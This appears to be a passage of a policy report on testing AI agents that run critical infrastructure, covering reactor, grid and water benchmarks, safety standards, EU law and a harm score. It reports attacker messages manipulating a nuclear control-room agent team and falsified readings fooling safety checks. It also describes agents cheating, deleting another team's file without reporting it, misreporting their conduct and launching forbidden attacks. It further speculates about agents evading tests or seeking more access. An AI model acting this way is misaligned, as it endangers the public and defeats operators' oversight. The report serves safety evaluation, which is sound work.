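*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested agents on shutting down and restarting a simulated nuclear reactor, a procedure with 26 steps and 66 control actions. A single agent reached 66.12% completion over 100 trials. A team with three kinds of agent, one to lead, one to plan and one to carry out the plan, reached 78.46% over another 100 trials.

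Both percentages match whole numbers of steps out of 2,600 (100 trials of 26 steps each), so they probably measure the average share of steps completed. If so, the team completed about 20 of the 26 steps per trial on average, and the single agent about 17.

The study defines three kinds of error: context overwriting, verification omission and rejection deadlock. Judging by their names, these occur when an agent loses earlier information, skips a check, or gets stuck because its proposals keep being rejected. The study also counts repeated searches for the same information, which waste time but don't necessarily cause an error. Dividing the work among several agents reduced some failures but introduced others that a single agent never had. For a reactor, skipping a check could be much worse than getting stuck, even if both reduce the completion rate equally.

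Records of what the agents did are therefore as important as their scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of two coding agents that fail a task, one through a small typing error and the other by deleting a branch of a project. A pass-or-fail test gives both the same score. Scores can also be too low, for example when a missing tool or an ambiguous task stops a capable agent from succeeding.

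Power grid planners regularly look for the pairs of lines whose loss would most overload the rest of the network. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this task, using a grid with 46 lines and transformers, or 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could run an exact check on only 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst.

GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst pairs on average, with wide variation between versions of the grid. Qwen3.5 found 8%, about the same as picking pairs at random. A simple script that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. The agents had the same ranking by load, so GPT-5.5 would have done better by following it. Another model, Command-R, found some severe cases but usually didn't submit a report.

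None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it. A script using that tool reduced the overloads by about 8%. The benchmark leaves out voltage, so an agent with a perfect score could still miss the kind of problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. GPT-5.5 is also older and weaker than the best models of December 2026.

*PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models did reasonably well at analysing one piece of grid equipment but struggled to analyse multiple pieces at once. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so giving such an agent more sensors or documents might not help much.

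### Water, freight and cold storage

Tests of language models in water systems are at an earlier stage. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a trial system for part of Amman, Jordan. Ordinary software simulates the pipes and flags pressures that are too high or too low, and a small language model writes a report on the network's condition. The system only monitors and advises; autonomous control is still under development.

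*WaterAdmin* (2026) uses language models to set targets for running a water network, based on information about local events. Its designers found the models poorly suited to producing exact numbers, so they ask for a level of demand, with level 1 the lowest, instead of a figure in litres. This limits the damage from a wrong digit, such as the one on the screen at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) applies agents to city drains, aiming to reduce floods and sewage overflows.

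These projects provide little evidence about K-water's system in South Korea, which uses older kinds of machine learning that fail in different ways from a language model. A language model's score in a simulated water network would not show whether K-water's dosing is safe.

The chemical-plant test is probably the closest guide to how an agent would handle an ammonia plant, since both have linked reactors, pumps and independent shutdown systems. The Beer Game tested how agents order stock, but not how they handle lorries or cold stores. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), in which agents carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, is closer to a transport emergency. The researchers examined the failures of four models, whose success rates ranged from 12% to 59%. In one run, the best of the four read a warning of an electrical fire and ended the exercise on its next turn.

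### A control room under hostile messages

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could talk a team of five AI agents into making a simulated nuclear plant unsafe. One agent commanded the team, two ran the main parts of the plant, one did minor work in the field and one gave independent safety advice. A session counted as a failure as soon as the team lost any of the plant's six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so no other language model had to judge the agents' words.

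An attacking program could send up to ten messages per session and saw some of their effects. In the main comparison, the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models, each of which filled all five roles in turn.

| Model | Sessions that ended in failure | Sessions in which only this model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
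| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |

No session defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap. But if each model failed independently at its own rate, the chance that a session would defeat at least one of them would be

1 − (0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879) ≈ 0.37

or about 55 sessions out of 149, and a session that defeated all four would be very unlikely. The actual result is close to this, with slightly more overlap than chance would produce. It is still encouraging, because language models tend to share wrong answers on ordinary test questions.

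A team that acted only when all four models agreed would have avoided every failure in these sessions. The researchers call this an upper limit because an attacker could adapt to such a team. Requiring agreement could also be unsafe if it delayed or blocked actions that the plant needs, such as cooling the reactor core.

Failures were much more common when the attacking program wrote new messages for each model than when recorded messages were replayed. Across 574 sessions per model, GPT-5.4 mini failed in 23.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. The replayed sessions were selected, which may explain part of the gap, but recorded attacks probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the replays but the higher of the two rates with new messages, so a utility could choose a different model depending on which result it read.

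Extra safeguards also affected the two models differently. Ten additional rules and checks cut GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. In one setting, adding the safety adviser reduced GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each of these four rates comes from only 72 sessions, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude version approved many requests that the GPT version rejected.

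The plant is a simplified model described in text, so the results show more about how agents handle pressure and authority than about how reactors behave. The percentages apply only to sessions with an attacker and do not estimate how often the team would lose a safety function on an ordinary shift.

### When an agent and its safety check share bad data

A safety check gives little protection if it relies on the same false readings as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. An operator receives requests to let some installations export more power, which raises the voltage. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5% above normal anywhere on the grid.

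The standard check uses a computer model of the grid to predict the voltage and statistical tests to detect bad data. It approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data were sound, but 95% when an attacker had falsified the readings from the solar installations, because the false readings were consistent enough to pass the tests.

Xia's alternative check takes separate readings from up to four smart meters at the points where the request is expected to raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading, then carries out part of the request and compares the actual change with the prediction. This check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the standard check, though Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the limit.

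The four independent meter readings gave much less protection when they were fed into the grid model than when they were used in a separate check, because the model blended them with the false data. When the attacker tailored the false data to each check, the separate check approved 20% of unsafe requests and the model with the added readings approved 78%. The backup probes at Taum Sauk were meant to provide the same kind of separate check.

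Honest mistakes in the records can cause similar errors. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases (separate sets of wires), the standard check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the separate check approved 12%. The separate check did worse here than against false readings because the smart meters' labels came from the same records.

Xia then had three Claude models act as the operator, with tools for reading the meters and testing part of a request. The models read the meters in 89–100% of episodes without being required to, although Xia had expected them to rely on the false estimate, as the standard check did. Across 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit.

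This habit was not fully reliable. When the attacker also planted a misleading note, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading the wrong meters. Opus 5.5 approved none. When the records listed the wrong phase, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet caused one and Opus caused none. The agents were also cautious, allowing only 68–76% of the extra solar power that would have been safe.

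Applying the separate check to the agents' decisions removed nearly all of these violations. In a later trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the check as a tool. When its use was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, since almost all the remaining ones had passed the check. A compulsory check would still matter for an agent with a reason to avoid it, but the trial did not include one. The study also covers only one local grid and one company's models.

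### The Energy Department's testbeds

In July 2026 the US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that an agent's performance depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as on the model. A benchmark that varies only the model can therefore fail to show how the agent would perform at a particular utility.

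In configuration transfer, one of Stormbreaker's two main methods, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. For example, a utility could keep its safety rules and replace the model behind its agent. It should run this test before every change of model, because GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had opposite results in the nuclear control room.

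In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the agent fails. On a simulated waterworks, they might start with one broken pump, then add a false water-level reading, and then a power cut. The utility could use the result to judge roughly how much difficulty the agent can handle, which it could not do from a single pass mark. But the result depends on the order in which testers add faults, and an agent that copes with five familiar faults may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

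Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed that the U.S. Department of Energy launched in April. Utilities and suppliers can upload their own AI models to Mjölnir and measure how well the models resist attacks, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The department's announcements describe the methods of both testbeds but give no results.

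### How agents behave when rules get in their way

Evidence about how readily agents break rules comes mostly from office and computing tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

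GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. Even a low rate could add up in a plant, since an AI operator that had 1,000 similar opportunities to cheat each year and took 0.8% of them would cheat eight times.

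It is less clear whether an agent would cheat at the same rate when running a pump. It might be more careful where people could get hurt, or face stronger pressure to meet a target. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

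Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating in cybersecurity tests too. They define cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a test or doing something the rules forbid. They did not ask any model to cheat, and they treat their figures as minimums because the program that searched the records may have missed some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. This is another reason not to rely on an AI operator's own account of an incident.

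Newer models can behave worse than older ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the test measured what the model would attempt, not what it could do in ordinary use. In real incidents in 2026, agents from OpenAI and other developers attacked outside systems when they had been told only to complete a cybersecurity test.

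### Which kinds of failure the tests can detect

| Test | Lack of skill | Manipulation by outsiders | Goals of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Yes | No | No |
| Reactor restart (*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*) | Yes | No | No |
| Grid overloads (Mylonas and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear control room (Lee and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No |
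| Solar power requests (Xia) | Yes, with wrong records | Yes, with falsified data | No |
| Office and computing tasks (Gray Swan) | No | No | Partly, through cheating |
| Cybersecurity tests (UK AISI) | No | No | Partly, through cheating |

Cheating is only partial evidence of misaligned goals. An agent that deletes another team's file to free up space is still trying to finish the task it received, and may have no plan beyond that. But the same behaviour could be dangerous in a plant if a safety limit prevented the agent from reaching its target. It would also show that the agent does not treat its rules as binding, which matters whatever its goals are.

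None of the infrastructure tests in the table gave the agent much to gain by deceiving its operators. A test for deception could give an agent a production target, a way to change a safety limit and a period when nobody seemed to be watching. Testers could then compare its reports with the record of its commands, as Joo and Kim did with the air dryer. Misbehaviour would be useful evidence, but good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be trustworthy or might have recognised the simulator.

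## How safety evaluations could weight each dependency

Tests of AI agents mostly measure how often they fail. An agent that breaks a rule in one run in a hundred may do little harm if it orders stock for one shop, but a great deal if it doses chlorine for a city. To decide which agents need the strictest tests, regulators also need to know how many people rely on each supply and how long they would go without it if it failed. Existing safety methods and laws cover part of this, mostly for one machine or one company at a time.

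### Failure bands for safety equipment

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. Engineers estimate how dangerous a plant would be without a particular safeguard. The greater the danger, the higher the level the safeguard must meet. For equipment that rarely has to act, such as an independent trip, each level is a range of probabilities that the equipment will fail when needed.

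| Safety integrity level | Chance that the equipment fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% |

A trip can break without anyone noticing until staff test it or the plant needs it. The average chance that it is broken at any moment is roughly

λT/2

where λ is the number of hidden faults per year and T is the number of years between tests. Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If staff test it every year, the chance is 0.5%, which is level 2. If they test it every four years, the chance is 2%, which is only level 1. An AI operator that postpones tests to save money can therefore weaken a safeguard without sending it a single command.

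For equipment that works continuously, as an AI operator in closed-loop control would, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Its lowest safety level requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years at one plant. The AI that moves two valves at ENEOS's chemical plant in Japan has run for a little over a tenth of that time. For software, the standard relies on strict design and checking methods instead of failure counts. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three levels above the lowest.

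The levels reflect injuries and damage from an accident at the plant and give little weight to customers who lose the product. An ammonia plant whose trips always worked could meet the standard even if frequent shutdowns left slaughterhouses without carbon dioxide. The probabilities also describe random faults, whereas a misaligned agent might wait until a trip was out of service for repair.

### Analysing one failure at a time

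In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail. They commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. A chlorine sensor that sticks might score 9 × 3 × 7 = 189, and a pump seal that often leaks 3 × 9 × 7 = 189, although only the stuck sensor could make a town ill. In their 2019 handbook, car makers replaced this multiplication with a table that puts severity first.

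The analysis can also miss causes that several parts share. At the Buncefield oil depot, it could have counted three alarms as separate safeguards, though all relied on the same gauge. Accidents in which nothing breaks are even harder to find this way. For example, many of the generators that disconnected in Spain in 2025 were operating as configured.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that analyzing components separately is not enough for AI agents, because the risks often come from interactions between components. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers list the commands that people and programs can give, then ask what would happen if each came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. For a power grid, they might ask what would happen if many generators disconnected at the same high voltage.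 STPA is good at finding such hazards but does not rank them.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, propose safeguards that do not require anyone to know what a model is capable of or what it wants. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related dangers. Their method limits three things:

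- The deployment context is the agent's job and the place where it works. Summarising old pump manuals and setting pump speeds are different contexts, even at the same waterworks.
- Affordances are the tools and connections the agent has, such as a link to the pump's controller.
- Permissions are what the agent may do through them, such as choosing a tank depth between three and five metres.

Owners should remove any affordance the job does not need and restrict the permissions on the rest. Stix and colleagues warn that a more capable AI might persuade staff to give it more affordances and permissions. They also expect commercial pressure to widen agents' access over time, so they want owners to repeat the review at set intervals.

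The playbook also sorts possible disasters by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. In 130 works on AI risk, Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost. Two of the 12 involved critical infrastructure. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so readers cannot use their graph to tell a short, severe failure from a long, mild one.

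Cost is also a poor measure for food. A lost harvest in a poor district may be worth less money than a day's lost trade in a rich city, but it can kill far more people. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could rate the harm to each person's health from 0 to 1. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they put all critical infrastructure in one high-stakes group. The playbook therefore gives no reason to test a waterworks more strictly than a cold store.

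The Australian guidance applies similar limits. Six agencies wrote it: CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Agents were already spreading into critical systems when CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

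The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend rating each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether people could reverse it. Reversibility is a useful addition to the older methods. If an AI operator sets a cold store's temperature too low, staff can raise it again, but they cannot restore vaccines that have frozen.

Most of the guidance is about language-model agents on ordinary computer networks, so it applies less to systems like K-water's chemical dosing in South Korea. Rating actions one at a time can also miss the combined effect of many sites doing the same thing. Cutting one waterworks' chlorine stock from 30 days to 10 is easy to reverse, but if hundreds did it just before a rail strike, suppliers could not refill them all.

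### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as road traffic and critical digital infrastructure such as data centres, but not fertilizer, cold storage or food logistics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, and adding to it would take a further legal act. The list also omits oil pipelines, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Colonial Pipeline.

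Some equipment in a cold store or an ammonia plant may come under another part of the Act. That part covers AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as machinery, if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. It would not cover software that decides how much fertilizer to make or which shop gets food first.

Most AI will probably not count as high-risk, even for water and electricity. To qualify, the AI has to be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user has to be a company that a member state has formally named as critical. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this category a "narrow gateway".

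The European Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of AI systems that do and do not count as high-risk. It classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not software that forecasts imbalances on a power grid every 15 minutes, although the Commission accepts that the software's errors could affect the grid's stability. Software that spots unusual data from a grid is high-risk if it supports critical decisions such as shutdowns, but not if it only gives staff more information. None of the water examples involves chlorine dosing. A dosing error could make people ill without damaging any pipes, so it is unclear whether an AI that sets the dose would count as high-risk.

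Two of the draft rules suit AI agents well. Several AI systems that work together toward a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts. Having a person approve the AI's decisions does not by itself take the system off the high-risk list. The European Commission says assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That is reasonable only if the backup works, and the backup batteries at Richmond's water plant failed.

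These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

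When governments decide which companies are critical, EU law requires them to consider how many people use the service, how long an interruption might last and what alternatives exist. But they name companies individually, so a hundred small water utilities could each fall below the threshold even if they all run the same AI model.

### A score for comparing failures

Al-Refai and colleagues want AI agents in critical industries to go through graded certification like that in aviation, where equipment has to meet stricter requirements if its failure would be worse. Their survey covers power grids but not water, food or fertilizer. Grading all of these would require some way to compare them. The following score is an illustration, not an established method:

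score = people served × share lost × days beyond the buffer × severity per day

The days beyond the buffer are the restoration time minus the buffer, or zero if the buffer is longer. Severity is 1 for a day without tap water, so one point is one person going without it for one day. All the figures in the table are invented, though some resemble real cases.

| Failure | People served | Share lost | Days beyond the buffer | Severity per day | Score |
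|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One water utility | 500,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 100 water utilities on one AI model | 50 million | 1 | 3 | 1 | 150 million |
| One ammonia plant | 19 million | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ten ammonia plants together | 190 million | 1 | 180 | 0.01 | 342 million |
| A national power grid | 50 million | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 75 million |
| One grocery wholesaler | 10 million | 0.2 | 14 | 0.1 | 2.8 million |
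| Refrigeration for a country's insulin | 100,000 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 7 million |

One ammonia plant scores zero because other plants replace its output before farmers run short. If ten plants fail together, the others may not have enough spare capacity, and the score rises to 342 million. A single water utility scores more than a single ammonia plant, but ten ammonia plants score more than 100 water utilities. The industry can therefore matter less than how many sites fail together and whether anything can replace them in time.

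The water example needs more care because its score rises only in proportion to the number of utilities. If 100 utilities each failed once a century, their scores would add up to the same total over the long run whether they failed separately or together. A shared failure would do more harm because the utilities would compete for the same repair crews and bottled water. If that competition extended the outage from three days to nine, the score would triple to 450 million.

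A failure that spreads to other supplies needs a separate entry for each supply it disrupts. If the national blackout lasted three days, it would score 300 million by itself (50 million × 3 × 2). If every town's tank held one day's water and the pumps had no generators, people would also lose tap water for two days, which would add 100 million.

The same formula can roughly estimate leverage if the restoration time is the time staff need to get the supply running without the AI. The water utility has a day's water in its tanks, so drills that cut this time from four days to 12 hours would lower its score from 1.5 million to zero.

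### Why the scores are uncertain

Nobody can say exactly how much worse a day without water is than a day with less food. In the table, the ten ammonia plants score more than twice as high as the 100 water utilities, but the two would tie if the severity of the fertilizer shortage were 0.0044 instead of 0.01. No one can estimate severity precisely enough to choose between those values. Regulators could calculate each score with a low and a high severity and act on the differences that appear in both cases.

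The fertilizer score is also probably too high. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off more nitrogen than ten large plants make, yet the 2026 cereal harvest shrank by less than 2%. If only a tenth of the food that depends on the ten plants were lost, their score would be 34 million, less than half the national blackout's score.

Harm also does not grow in proportion to time. The score is the same for 1.5 million people who lose water for one day and 500,000 who lose it for three, but the second group is in much greater danger if bottled water does not arrive. A better score would raise the severity with each additional day, though this would require even more guesses.

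Nobody knows how likely an AI operator is to be misaligned, and multiplying the score by an invented probability would make it look more exact than it is. Regulators can instead work out how likely a failure would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose they value each point at £20, so a failure of the single water utility costs £30 million, and a yearly drill that would prevent the harm costs £60,000. The drill is worth paying for if the chance of such a failure is above 0.2% a year (£60,000 ÷ £30 million). Failures caused by storms, software faults and staff mistakes count towards that chance as well as those caused by misaligned AI, so many drills would be worthwhile even if misalignment is very rare.

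Attackers could also use a published ranking to choose targets. Regulators could publish the method and national totals but keep the scores of individual sites confidential. European rules already allow some secrecy of this kind, since a company does not have to tell its AI supplier that a government has named it as critical. But too much secrecy would hide shared dependencies from the people who could fix them. If two utilities may not say which model they use, for example, they cannot discover that they rely on the same one unless a regulator with a confidential list tells them.

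Companies might report unrealistically short restoration times to get a low score and lighter tests, so the times should come from drills, not from the companies' own estimates.

### What to test

Testers can learn a lot without relying on the agent's behaviour, which matters because an agent might behave well only when it recognises a test. To measure its authority, for example, they can log in to a copy of the plant's software with the agent's account and try every command. They should try to exceed the set-point limits, change those limits, silence an alarm, postpone an inspection and place a large order. If the account can do something the company did not list, the agent has more authority than the company thinks.

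They should repeat this after every significant change, because access tends to grow. The six agencies describe an invented company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust it, and an intruder who breaks into a minor tool can then approve payments.

Testers can check an independent trip by feeding the AI operator a false reading and confirming that the trip still acts on its own sensor. They should also identify everything the trip shares with the AI, including sensors, power supplies, network connections and software. Each trip needs physical testing often enough to maintain its required safety integrity level, and the AI operator should not be able to postpone those tests.

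Testers can find out whether people could do without the AI by disconnecting it while demand is high, since a test at low demand would show little. They could begin on a simulator and then try one real site, with full tanks and the AI ready to resume. They should measure how long the supply stays within its limits and whether the staff keep up with the work. If one control room supports many sites, testers should disconnect the AI at several of them at once.

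A manual restart is more demanding, because the staff begin with a plant that has already stopped. An ordinary night shift, not a team picked for the drill, should restart it without the AI or the records it keeps. The Richmond plant needed an electrician when none was on duty. Stopping an ammonia plant just for a drill would lose days of production, so its owner could instead time the restart that follows planned maintenance. A water company could practise on one pumping station while others supply the town. If the restart takes longer than the buffer lasts, the company should train more people or store more before it gives the AI further authority.

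When sites share a model, the regulator must test them as a group. To do this, it needs to know which utilities run the same model, software version or cloud service. If most of their AI operators make the same mistake in a simulated emergency, the regulator should score those utilities as one large site and apply the tests that a site of that size would need.

The utilities' emergency plans need the same check. If 20 towns all plan to hire the same repair company and water lorries, each plan may work in a drill, but they cannot all work on the same day.
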